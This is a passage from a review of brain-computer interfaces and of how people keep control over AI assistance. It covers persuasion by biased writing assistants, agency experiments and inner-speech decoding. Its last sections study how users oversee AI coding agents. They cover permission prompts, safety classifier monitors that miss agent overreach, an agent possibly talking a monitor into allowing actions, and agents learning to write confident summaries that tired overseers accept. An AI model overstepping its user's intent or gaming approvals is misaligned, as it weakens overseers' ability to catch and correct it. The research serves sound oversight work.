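Reading a draft before approving it protects users only if they still know what they wanted to say. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote unaided, while others used an assistant based on the language model GPT-3, which the researchers had set up to generate arguments for one side. People with a biased assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to write a post supporting the assistant's assigned side. They were also more likely to support that side in a survey afterwards.

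Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others followed this with two preregistered experiments on other public issues, involving 2,582 participants in total. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the AI's position, and most participants didn't notice that the suggestions were biased. Warning them about the bias did not prevent the shift. The information in the suggestions did not fully explain the shift, so something about writing with them seems to have mattered too.

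None of these participants depended on the assistant, since they could easily ignore a suggestion and type their own sentence. The man with ALS who used a speech implant at home could speak about eight times as fast with it as through trained interpreters, so rejecting his device's help would have slowed him far more. If a device offered him whole sentences, he would have more reason than a typist to accept one that was only roughly right. The effect on what people say therefore seems likely to carry over to BCI users, and could well be larger.

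It is less clear that their beliefs would shift as much. The researchers made their assistants argue for a position, whereas a speech decoder mostly chooses between words that fit the sounds the user is attempting, and is biased towards what people commonly say. A patient who tries to refuse treatment and hears the device say "I do want treatment" is more likely to be alarmed than persuaded. People's views about their own medical care are also presumably firmer than their views about social media. The experiments more closely resemble systems that suggest complete replies, especially on subjects the user hasn't thought much about.

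The experiments also involved short writing tasks, while an implant user might work with the same model for years, and over that time might learn to spot its habits or come to talk like it. A trial could record each user's opinions through a channel that doesn't use an assistant, then randomly assign users to assistants with different biases on some harmless topic and follow them for months.

### Assistance that drifts from the user's goals

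So far the assistance has stayed the same from one use to the next. Nagarajan is concerned with systems that keep adapting, and argues that they can get better at the wrong thing. If a system learns from signs of success that are easy to measure, such as how quickly the user accepts a suggestion, it may improve on those while moving away from what the user cares about. Nagarajan calls this "neuroadaptive overfitting" and defines it by two changes that happen together as assistance adapts:

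ΔP > 0 while ΔG < 0

P is a short-term measure of performance, such as speed. G is a lasting goal the researchers specified in advance, such as saying what one means.

Suppose a user in pain tries to say so, and the device suggests "I'm fine, thanks". The user is tired and lets it pass, so the system counts the suggestion as a success and makes it more probable next time. Correcting it then takes more effort, so the user does so less often. Speed and acceptance both rise, while the carers hear less about the pain. Training only on sentences that users have marked as correct, as the BrainGate speech decoder did, makes this less likely, provided that users don't mark sentences as correct just to get on with the conversation.

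Similar problems could arise outside speech. A robotic aid that does most of a stroke patient's exercise for them will improve their immediate performance, but the patient may need the effort and the errors to relearn the movement. Nagarajan uses the term "over-assistance" for a system that is too forceful from the start and never changes, and distinguishes this from neuroadaptive overfitting.

The proposed remedy is a "gate" that adjusts the amount of help from moment to moment, based on the decoder's evidence and uncertainty, the stakes, the user's fatigue, and the goals that the user or a clinician has set. When the user's intention is clear and the stakes are low, the gate allows fast assistance, such as completing a word. When the uncertainty is moderate, it might show the user several alternatives. When the uncertainty or the stakes are high, it requests explicit confirmation, does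 nothing, or returns control to the user.

Nagarajan presents this as a framework to test and reports no trial of it. The treatment example suggests that a confidence score can be misleading. At 71% confidence, a sensible gate would ask the patient to confirm. But if the prior favoured "I do want treatment" by 100 to 1, the decoder's confidence in the same wrong sentence would be 96%, and a gate that asked only below 90% would let it through. A more lopsided prior raises the decoder's confidence when it overrules the user. It would be better for the gate to ask when the signal and the prior disagree, which the calculation of the signal's contribution detects in both cases.

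The other difficulty is judging the stakes. If a user tries to say "I can't breathe" and the decoder's best guess is a remark about the weather, a gate that checks only the best guess won't trigger a confirmation request. It would have to check whether any reasonably likely alternative was serious.

### The price of confirmation

Confirming every sentence would be slow. The BrainGate participant's sentences averaged about 11 words, which take 12 seconds at 56 words a minute. If he had spent three more seconds confirming each one, his speed would have dropped to about 45 words a minute. Over his 183,060 sentences, the confirmations would have taken more than 150 hours. Confirming one sentence in 20 would have slowed him by less than one word a minute, so the case for a gate is strongest if it can identify which sentences need confirming.

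The confirmation has to be reliable too. If the patient answers "Is that right?" through the same decoder, and the language model rates "yes" as more likely, the prior may override a "no" as well. The device should treat the two answers as equally likely or take the answer through a different channel. The jaw clench in Douglas and colleagues' kitchen was such a channel, and it was quick because the robot went ahead unless the user objected. That is convenient for choosing a drink, but treating silence as consent to a medical decision would be dangerous, since the user might be asleep or unable to clench.

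Users may have good reasons to choose speed anyway. A joke told three seconds late may not be worth making, and a person who pauses to check each sentence will often lose their turn in a conversation. People without implants also say things slightly wrong and carry on. Nagarajan accepts that some users may deliberately choose speed or automation over fine control, and that extensive help can make a BCI practical when it would otherwise be too tiring.

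The choice is more meaningful if users know what they are giving up. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) point out that people can't easily observe how a system interprets their brain signals, which leaves them open to manipulation. A user reading the finished sentence can't tell how much of it came from their signal. A device could show this, for example by shading the words that the language model mostly supplied. It could also let users pick a fast setting for chatting with friends and a slower one for talking to a doctor or a bank.

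## Experiments and interviews on whether users feel and keep control

When a language model completes a sentence or a copilot steadies a cursor, the user may feel that they produced the result whether or not they did. Psychologists can measure that feeling. With a BCI, they can also let a person intend one movement and give them a different one, which is almost impossible with a healthy arm.

### Measuring the feeling of control

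The simplest method is to ask people, after each action, whether they caused it. Their answers capture a judgement, which the review *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* distinguishes from the feeling that accompanies an action before people reflect on it. *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* warns that participants may give the answer they think the researcher wants, and that the question itself may disturb the feeling.

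Intentional binding experiments try to measure people's sense of control without asking them about it directly. A participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later and estimates the gap. People judge the gap to be shorter when they pressed the key voluntarily than when a magnetic pulse to the motor cortex made the finger move. Many researchers therefore treat a shortened gap as a sign that the action felt voluntary. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, found support for this in an aircraft supervision task, where the shortening varied with the level of automation and was related to how much control people said they had.

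Others think binding has little to do with intention. In a 2019 study by Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues, people either pressed a button themselves or watched a virtual hand press it, and virtual reality matched what they saw and heard in the two cases. Binding was equally strong in both. On this view, the perceived gap between press and tone shrinks because people believe the press caused the tone, whoever pressed the button. A binding experiment with a robotic hand could then show normal binding even if the participant felt like a spectator.

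### Reversed and faked feedback

In *Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces*, Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues (2022) studied one man whose spinal cord injury had paralysed his hands. An implant with 96 electrodes recorded from the hand area of his motor cortex, and a stimulator on his forearm contracted the muscles, so his own hand made the movement. On each trial, he was cued to open or close his hand, or to bend or straighten his thumb. The stimulator produced the cued movement in half the trials and the opposite movement in the rest. He then said whether he had felt in control.

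In one experiment, the participant saw the movement only on a virtual arm on a screen. He felt in control on 93.8% of the trials in which the arm moved correctly and 5.2% of those in which it did the opposite. In another, he could feel his hand move but not see it, and he felt in control on 97.5% of the correct trials and 8.8% of the opposite ones. A third experiment combined the two kinds of feedback.

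| Movement he saw | Movement he felt | Trials on which he felt in control |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% |
| Reversed | Correct | 68.9% |
| Correct | Reversed | 52.2% |
| Reversed | Reversed | 7.6% |

What he felt mattered somewhat more than what he saw. This is surprising because he couldn't sense the position of his finger joints. Serino and colleagues suggest he may have learned to recognise how the stimulation for each movement felt on his skin.

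When he tried to open his hand and the stimulator closed it, the activity in his motor cortex soon came to resemble the activity for closing. This weakened the decoder's evidence that he wanted to open his hand and strengthened its evidence that he wanted to close it. Feedback on the screen did not have this effect. A device that moves the body wrongly may therefore be briefly less able to detect that its user objects. This is another reason to give users a separate way to object, like the jaw clench in the simulated kitchen.

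The man's answers show that he noticed blatant reversals, but not that he would have noticed a machine acting without him, because the cue had already specified the movement to the computer. If the stimulator had always produced the cued movement, regardless of his brain signals, he would probably have said yes nearly every time.

Other researchers have tested this with sham feedback, which makes a BCI appear to succeed regardless of the brain signal. According to *Mine Works Better*, which summarises several of these experiments, people reported agency even when they had no control. In one experiment, the response could be up to three seconds out of step with the person's attempt. In another, people rated their agency over a robot at 3.1 out of 7 when it responded to 80% of their attempts, and at 4.6 when sham responses raised the apparent rate to 90%. Feedback that exaggerated people's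 success helped those who were bad at using the BCI, but made those who had been good at it worse.

Like sham feedback, AI assistance replaces part of what the user did with something better. Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015), in *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, found that a mismatch between decoded brain activity and the movement on the screen usually weakened the sense of agency, but could strengthen it when the mismatch corrected a badly controlled movement. Kumar and Srinivasan, cited in the review of human-computer interaction, found that once people controlled the goal of an action, control over its details made no difference to their sense of agency.

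This is good for the paralysed man in the copilot experiment, who wanted to put blocks on crosses and had no reason to care whether he or the AI controlled the end of the movement. It also means that feeling in control is a poor safeguard, since users feel equally in control whether an AI system follows their goal or has predicted or suggested it.

### A robotic hand and healthy users

In *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency* (Caspar, De Beir and colleagues, 2021), thirty volunteers with full use of their bodies first pressed a key with their own finger and estimated the delay before a tone. They then did the same with a robotic hand, which pressed the key when EEG electrodes over the motor cortex picked up an imagined hand movement. The researchers excluded three people whose muscles were active during the imagery.

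The average estimate was the same for people's own hand and the robot's, and a Bayesian test favoured "no difference" by about 5 to 1. Caspar and colleagues conclude that people don't need sensations from their muscles to feel agency. The result is less clear when broken down by delay. At the shortest delay, people judged the gap to be 210 milliseconds with their own hand and 290 with the robot's. At the longest delay, the order reversed, and they judged it to be 624 milliseconds with their own hand and 541 with the robot's. The averages may match because these two differences cancelled out. Perhaps people were worse at judging time in the robotic task, which always came second and tired them more.

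Volunteers also rated how closely the robotic hand's movements had followed their will. Those with more accurate decoders gave higher ratings, although nobody had told them their accuracy. The correlation was 0.44, so accuracy accounted for about a fifth of the variation in ratings between people. But on individual trials, the ratings were unrelated to the estimated delays. If binding and ratings both measured one feeling of agency, they should have been correlated. The result fits equally well with Suzuki's criticism of binding and with the idea that feeling and judgement are separate. For BCIs, the ratings seem more useful than binding because they at least reflect how well the device works.

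### When an implant-driven action begins

Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025), in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, studied when a person feels the intention behind an implant-driven movement. The participant was the man from the reversed-feedback experiments, as *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* confirms. He held a ball and squeezed it whenever he felt like it. The decoder detected the attempt, the stimulator closed his hand, and a tone sounded 300 milliseconds later. Meanwhile, he watched a dot circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds. After each trial, he reported where the dot had been when he intended to move, when he moved or when he heard the tone.

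The researchers could remove any link in this chain. When they closed his hand without waiting for an intention, he judged that the movement happened 171 milliseconds later than he did for movements he had intended. When he intended a movement but they kept the stimulator off, he judged that the intention came about 200 milliseconds earlier than he did when the movement followed. Intention and action therefore seemed closer together in time when both occurred. Noel and colleagues call this a new form of binding. Nobody could have shown it in a person with an intact spinal cord, because that person's intentions can't be disconnected from their movements.

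The decoder's output began to differ between intended and unintended movements 1,100 milliseconds before the hand moved. The participant reported feeling the intention 597 milliseconds before the movement, which would put it half a second after the decoder's output began to differ. His clock readings were unreliable, because he also reported his movements about half a second before they happened. If he misdated his intentions by the same amount, he felt them only about 70 milliseconds before moving, about a second after the decoder's output began to differ.

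That lead exists only in averages over many trials. On a typical single trial, the decoder's output didn't rise clearly above its noise until about 70 milliseconds before the movement. A simpler average of the firing of neurons near the electrodes began to change within 14 milliseconds of the moment he reported intending to move, give or take about 120 milliseconds. An implant of this kind therefore can't reliably predict what its user will do a second from now. A better decoder, or electrodes in areas further upstream, might make that possible. Other researchers have found neurons in the frontal lobe that change their firing 700 to 1,500 milliseconds before people report an intention.

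These results all come from one man with years of practice and an unusual sense of time. *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations* reports an EEG version of the agency-rating experiment in healthy people, but nobody has repeated the clock experiment with a second implant user.

### Stopping a movement already under way

People often prepare to do something and then don't do it. With a keyboard, this has no consequences, because nothing happens until they press a key. A decoder that responds to the preparation could send a message before its user has had a chance to reconsider.

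Schultze-Kraft and colleagues (2016) tested how late a person can still stop a movement, in an experiment that *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* describes as a duel between person and computer. Ten people had a button on the floor and a light on a screen. They won a point by pressing the button with a foot while the light was green, and lost one if they pressed after it had turned red. At first the computer turned the light red at random, and people won about two trials in three. It then timed the red light by using EEG to detect the readiness potential, a slow change in voltage over the motor areas that can begin more than a second before a voluntary movement, and people won only about one trial in three.

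When the light turned red more than about 200 milliseconds before the leg muscles became active, people almost never moved. When it turned red later, they usually couldn't help starting to move, although they sometimes stopped before reaching the button. To check that the early predictions were real, the researchers left the light green for some of the computer's predictions. Many of these came well over 200 milliseconds before a press. So at least some of the people who saw a red light that early and stayed still had been about to press and had cancelled.

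*Probing for Intentions* compares this with an estimate of 130 milliseconds from an experiment by Matsuhashi and Hallett. Both intervals presumably include the time it takes to notice a signal and react to it, so people who change their minds without a prompt might be able to do so even later.

If a decoder acted one second before a movement, its user would lose about 800 milliseconds in which they could have cancelled, but someone who gives 500 commands a day would save about eight minutes daily. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* concludes that early signals should never trigger critical actions, because the point of no return varies between movements and may be impossible to identify in a single case. Early signals could still be useful for steps that are easy to undo. For example, a device might load a payment page when it detects that the user is preparing to move, but pay only after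 the user completes the command.

Users probably can't solve the problem by hiding their preparation to move. In the neurofeedback experiment *Suppress Me if You Can*, people saw the size of their readiness potential after every movement and tried to make it as small as possible, but there was no evidence that they could. Users also can't count on noticing when a machine has intervened. *The effect of electrical muscle stimulation on intentional binding* (Nagai, Matsui and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which well-timed stimulation made people push a button sooner than they would have on their own, while they still felt that they had done it.

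The presses in the duel had no purpose, and people chose when to make them. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* reports evidence that the readiness potential is absent when people make deliberate choices with consequences. If so, a decoder that relies on this signal would miss many of the decisions that matter most, and the 200-millisecond figure is a poor guide to how long people can keep reconsidering them. Someone deciding whether to let an AI agent sell their shares may change their mind several times before they begin to prepare any movement.

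### Inner speech and the password

Speech implants raise a similar problem, because people silently say many things they don't mean to say aloud. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) studied this in four people with electrodes in the motor cortex. One was the man with ALS who used a speech implant at home.

The researchers first compared participants' brain activity when they tried to say, imagined saying, heard and read seven short words. Each word produced much the same pattern in every case, but the pattern was weaker when participants only imagined saying, heard or read the word. For one woman, a simple decoder identified 98% of the words she tried to say aloud and 73% of those she imagined saying, compared with the 14% expected from guessing.

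Three participants then imagined whole sentences while a decoder turned them into text in real time. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the word error rates were 14%, 24% and 33%. Two of them also tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, with error rates ranging from 26% to 54%. The best results for attempted speech have far lower error rates, of a few per cent. The participants still preferred imagining speech, because trying to speak with weakened muscles is tiring and produces distracting noises. Kunz and colleagues think inner speech might eventually reach the speed of ordinary conversation, since it doesn't depend on breath control.

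Participants had agreed to imagine all those sentences. To find out whether private speech could leak, the researchers gave them tasks that people tend to do by talking to themselves, without mentioning inner speech. One woman memorised a series of three arrows and then moved a joystick in those directions. The researchers could read the arrows from her speech area while she waited, but they could read nothing when she had only one arrow to remember or when she memorised a drawing made of three lines. She most likely remembered the three arrows by silently repeating something like "up, right, up".

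In another task, two participants counted shapes of a particular colour in a crowded grid. A decoder restricted to number words produced numbers that tended to rise as the count went on. With its ordinary large vocabulary, the decoder averaged 0.45 number words per trial for one participant and 2.0 for the other, compared with 0 and 0.09 when they imagined unrelated sentences. So it picked up some inner speech that participants hadn't been told to produce, but with the large vocabulary it caught only a fraction of the count.

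Open-ended thought was harder still to decode. The decoder produced 22 words on average when the participant with ALS thought about something verbal, such as a favourite film quotation, and about 6 when he tried to clear his mind. Most of the output was gibberish, with an occasional plausible phrase. The researchers chose not to publish it, partly to protect the participants' privacy and partly because they couldn't tell whether it reflected what anyone had been thinking. A decoder like this could still do harm if someone mistook the gibberish for a confession.

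Kunz and colleagues tested two safeguards. The first keeps implants that decode attempted speech from also decoding inner speech. Trying to speak shifts brain activity in a way that imagining speech doesn't, even in a man who could move only his eyes. The researchers trained a decoder on examples of inner speech labelled as silence, and it learned to ignore inner speech without getting worse at decoding attempted speech. They tested this on recordings, not in live use.

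The second safeguard is an imagined password for implants that decode inner speech. The decoder produced no output unless the user first imagined saying "chittychittybangbang", a phrase chosen because it is distinctive and rarely comes up. One woman imagined 40 sentences, each once with the password and once without. The system responded correctly in 79 of the 80 trials (98.75%).

This is a promising result from a small test. Even if none of the 40 sentences without the password got through, the true leak rate could still be as high as 7%. The sentences came from a screen and used only 50 words, whereas a person's private thoughts over a day are far more varied. Thinking about an imagined password may also be enough to say it, so a user who wonders whether the device is locked could unlock it by accident if the thought includes the password. The password blocks only the output. The electrodes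 keep recording, so it offers no protection against someone who has the recordings and different software.

Authorising output with a password, though, takes much less time than confirming each sentence. The password takes a second or two to imagine and covers everything the user says until the device locks again.

### What users say

Implant users live with their devices for years, far longer than the seconds a laboratory task lasts. In *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2019), Frederic Gilbert and colleagues interviewed six people with epilepsy who had tested an implant that warned them when a seizure was likely. The implant recorded from the surface of the brain and sent its forecast to a handheld unit with coloured lights. It did not stimulate the brain or carry out commands, so the patient alone decided what to do about a warning.

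Seizure-warning devices of the same kind had opposite effects on different people. One woman came to experience the device as part of herself and became more confident, because she could take medication or get somewhere safe before a seizure. Another patient came to feel less in control and became depressed, because the warnings were a constant reminder of the illness. Six interviews are too few to show how common either reaction is. But they show that warnings alone can change how much control people feel they have, and that people can feel less in control even when the warnings give them more opportunity to act.

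People who use BCIs tend to describe themselves as the ones acting. *What is it like to use a BCI?* (Kögel et al., 2020), an interview study, found that users saw themselves as active operators of the technology and valued it for letting them take part in social life. Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first patient, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 that he at first moved the cursor by trying to move his hand. Then he found that he could just think of where the cursor should go, and he was astonished when it went there. A good interface should feel like this, but it also leaves the user less time to veto an action between considering it and performing it.

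The man with ALS has said that losing his speech was like being trapped. Researchers later gave him a synthetic voice modelled on recordings from before his illness, and he said it felt like his real voice. His judgement matters more here than any outsider's, but it is only about the voice, and he would need to check the words separately.

### Losing a device

People who rely on an implant also depend on whoever maintains it. NeuroVista, the company behind the seizure-warning device, ran out of money. *A brain implant changed her life. Then it was removed against her will*, a 2023 article in MIT Technology Review, describes Rita Leggett, an Australian participant who had come to regard the implant as part of herself. She and her husband tried to find a way to keep it. She was the last person in the trial to give it up, and she grieved for it for years.

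Ian Burkhart, who is paralysed from a diving accident, received an implant in 2014 that let him use one hand again in the laboratory. Surgeons removed it in 2021. He had known from the start that the study would end, but he has said how hard it was to lose the same movement twice.

Companies sometimes stop supporting implants that people still have in their bodies. IEEE Spectrum reported in 2022 that Second Sight, which made a retinal implant for blind people, had stopped supporting it after running into financial trouble. More than 350 people had received the company's implants. One of them was in a New York subway station when hers stopped working for good. These users can't get repairs or replacement parts, so if an implant fails, they have to choose between having surgery to remove it and leaving it in their eye.

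These people all lost control because a company or a study ended, not because a decoder misread them or an AI overruled them. Experiments on agency can't detect this risk, which may be the most serious one for a user who has no other way to move, see or speak.

### Public attitudes

In a November 2021 Pew Research Center survey of a representative sample of 10,260 American adults, 78% said they would not want a computer chip in their brain that would let them process information far more quickly and accurately. Only 13% thought widespread use of such chips would be good for society, 56% thought it would be bad, and the rest weren't sure.

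They were much more favourable to medical uses, and 77% supported implants that would help paralysed people move. Chips would be more acceptable to 59% if people could turn the effects on and off, and to 53% if they didn't require surgery. Pew ran the survey before Neuralink had implanted anyone, and people were imagining a device that doesn't exist, so their views may change if they meet someone who has one. The answers are better evidence about current demand than about what people would do if their colleagues started getting implants.

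### From restored ability to added ability

In both the experiments and the testimony, people readily treat a device as their own when it promptly does what they want, but the threats to that feeling differ. In the laboratory, a wrong movement threatens it for only seconds. The patient who became depressed by the seizure warnings had a device that made no movements, and asking "Did you cause that?" would not have revealed the problem.

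Neither the experiments nor the interviews measure actual control directly. Paralysed users almost certainly gain it. If a man's hand never closes when he wants it to, and an implant closes it nine times out of ten, the outcome now depends on his intention. The same implant would reduce control for someone whose hand already closes as intended 99 times out of 100. A healthy person would need a device that works better than the hand, and the sham-feedback experiments suggest that they couldn't tell whether it did just from feeling in control.

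Evidence on effort supports the same conclusion. Participants with damaged speech liked inner speech because it was easier than trying to talk, but talking takes most people hardly any effort. Caspar's volunteers, who could have pressed the key themselves, rated their mental fatigue on a scale of 0 to 10. Their ratings rose from 1.4 to 3.1 when they used a finger and from 3.3 to 6.1 when they used the robotic hand. An implant with a stronger signal would probably be less tiring than EEG.

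Losing a device would also affect a healthy user differently, because they could go back to a keyboard. The loss would be small for someone who had used the implant only to write faster, but larger for someone who had come to supervise a hundred AI agents through it and could no longer follow them on a screen.

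## Observations of people overseeing AI agents

People already supervise AI agents for hours a day with a keyboard and a screen, so records of their work can show whether a slow connection makes them miss mistakes. Much of the published data concerns Claude Code, an agent from Anthropic that writes programs, edits files and runs commands on its user's computer. Anthropic reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, and has analysed about 400,000 sessions from some 235,000 people. The data calls for some caution because Anthropic sells the product and chooses which figures to publish.

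Overseeing an agent takes several steps. Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder that it has mistaken for a spare copy. The user has to notice that this command matters more than the last twenty, read it, understand what it would do on this computer, judge whether they want that, and refuse. A read link could speed up only the refusal, while a write link might speed up the reading and perhaps some of the understanding.

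### Approvals and interruptions

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default stopped before running most commands and asked for permission. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them.

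The rate does show how little information users send. An answer that is "yes" 97% of the time carries about 0.19 bits by the entropy formula. Fifty such answers carry less than the 10 bits an expert typist produces in one second.

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval, and users reject 39% of those plans. The answer carries about 0.96 bits, five times as much as an answer to a permission request, though users type both on the same keyboard. Users may reject plans more often because plans are written in ordinary language and users know best what they want built. Plans may also be wrong more often than single commands, and many rejections are probably requests for changes. Whatever the reason, users who object can easily say so with a keyboard.

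According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point turned off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for the tool that runs commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests turned off.

An Anthropic study from February 2026, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, looked at how these habits change with experience. Blockchain News gives the main figures. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent between messages from the user.)

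CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a copy of the study's findings, describes a change in how people oversee agents, from reviewing each action to stepping in only when needed. That is plausible, but the rise in interruptions is weak evidence of vigilance, because people who have switched off approval requests can no longer object by refusing an action and can only interrupt. According to The Decoder, the same numbers show that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

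Most agent turns are too short to give people much time to watch. The median was about 45 seconds, according to a summary on the site jc-aiwiki, while the longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as reposted by The Greek Courier, reports that the average number of human interventions per session among Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The agent may have needed less correction, or the staff may have paid less attention. Counts of approvals and interruptions can't show which happened, because they leave out the mistakes that nobody caught.

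### A planted dangerous command

Researchers can count missed mistakes only if they know where the mistakes are. For a coding study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

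The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time. Anthropic gave the same commands to a classifier, an AI system that labels each action "allow" or "block", and it blocked 89% of them. Readers can calculate the full comparison from the published totals.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

Adding the human to the classifier would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's. Some of the commands may have been hard for anyone to recognise.

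Testers refused about 17% of requests early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They may have become bored, or people who click quickly may get through more requests, in which case the testers who reached the fiftieth may have been less careful from the start.

The testers worked in a test environment where nothing of theirs was at risk, and people protecting their own files would presumably look harder. But if ordinary users also caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while refusing 3% of requests overall, their approval would lower the chance that a command is dangerous by only about a tenth.

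Nothing in the experiment suggests that the testers were short of bandwidth. The command was on the screen, and refusing it took almost no effort. The experiment can't distinguish a tester who never looked at the command from one who read it without understanding it, because both count as approvals. An eye tracker could help tell them apart.

Experts who examine the evidence themselves can still show automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Experience reduced the effect but didn't come close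 to removing it, even though all the radiologists could see the images.

### Reading and understanding AI-written code

A shortage of bandwidth is easiest to find in reading, because a person needs many hours to read what a language model can write in one. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that AI generates three quarters of Google's new code, up from a quarter in October 2024, and that human developers then review it. Hale (2026) names reviewing as the next bottleneck in *AI agents are great at writing new code*. Tools that make the author's work easier can add to the reviewer's. Anthropic says that business users who let its classifier replace permission requests submit about 25% more code changes, which also have to be reviewed.

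People who review agents' work cope by reading less of it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues of experienced developers who oversee coding agents. The developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both assumptions are reasonable most of the time, but the first fails when the agent departs from its plan, and the second when no test covers the thing that broke. The developers had also become distant from the code, which made even simple problems hard to find and fix. Reading faster would not remove that difficulty for someone who didn't write the program and doesn't know why it is arranged as it is.

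In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), four small groups of experts from psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, using a model solution. That is under 15 seconds per answer, enough to read about 57 words at an ordinary speed, leaving no time to think.

Participants often checked every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They were more satisfied with approaches that used their judgement, such as working out where the AI tended to be too generous or concentrating on borderline cases. The workshops were about people's experiences and needs, so they don't show whether these approaches caught more wrong grades. Faster reading would have helped these participants, but they would still have had to decide what grade each partly correct answer deserved.

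People do more than check AI-written code. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of the company's models, finds that some components of AI research are becoming automated while humans remain involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, still needed a human to steer or contribute. This figure measures involvement, and a person can steer a change without catching its errors. But it is consistent with the high rejection rate for plans. People seem to have much more to say about the direction of the work than about individual commands.

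### How overseeing may wear people down

Mitchell and colleagues offer a broader explanation of why overseers miss things. An agent's user has to get work done while also watching for harm, and each approval request interrupts the work. The information the user needs is spread across plans, commands, reasoning and messages between components, some of which disappear before anyone can check them. The user may be unable to find out even simple things, such as why the agent chose one tool over another. The agent also proposes something before the user has formed a view, so the user tends to start from the proposal. A faster link would help with the volume of material but would do little about the other problems.

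Their central claim is that overseeing AI erodes the abilities needed to do it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. As a machine does more of the work, its operator gets less practice but still has to take over in the rare cases that need the most skill.

Some of the most direct evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in several centres who had begun using AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% before they started using it to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients could account for part of the drop. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, cite it alongside research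 on navigation and essay writing, and acknowledge that the combined evidence points in one direction but is not conclusive.

Margondai and colleagues also use the word "bandwidth", but they mean the attention a person has free for active judgement, which no cable or electrode supplies. In their theory, which they don't test, this attention recovers within minutes or hours if the flow of information slows down, while a lost skill takes weeks or years to rebuild. Someone who has to take over from a machine in an emergency doesn't have time for either. They also argue that when information arrives too fast, people go from making decisions to just receiving information. If they are right, a write link that only delivered more of an agent's output could make its user a worse overseer.

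Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while a plan is unfolding, and that agents are changing too quickly for people's habits to keep up. The Claude Code data provide some support for both views. Users change their methods with experience and push back on plans, but the testers refused less often as a single session went on.

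Inattentive approvals can also affect how an agent behaves in later sessions. If a developer trains the agent on what users approve, a tired "yes" counts as a success, and the agent may learn to write the confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people accept. Nagarajan raises much the same concern about brain implants that learn from accepted suggestions.

### Help for the overseer, and what it costs

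Since August 2026, Anthropic has been making its classifier the default in place of permission requests. The classifier's first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking, so it would wrongly flag about 850 of 10,000 ordinary actions. The second stage reasons about the flagged actions and cuts the false alarms to about 40, but it also lets more real problems through. In a set of 52 actions where an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the first stage alone missed 6.6% and both stages together missed 17%.

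In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified an action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, one user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, which doesn't clearly permit overwriting the project's history. The user knew what they had meant and could have settled the matter with one bit. This suggests having software look for danger and ask the person only about their intentions.

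Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the classifier that looks for overreach, so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. In tests, adding those explanations and the results of earlier commands made the classifier worse at catching overreach. This gives some practical support to low-bandwidth oversight, in which the overseer isn't shown everything, but the result may not carry over to people because the classifier is an AI.

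The evidence from real use also favours the classifier, though less clearly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users weren't randomly assigned, and those who keep manual approval may do so because their work is riskier.

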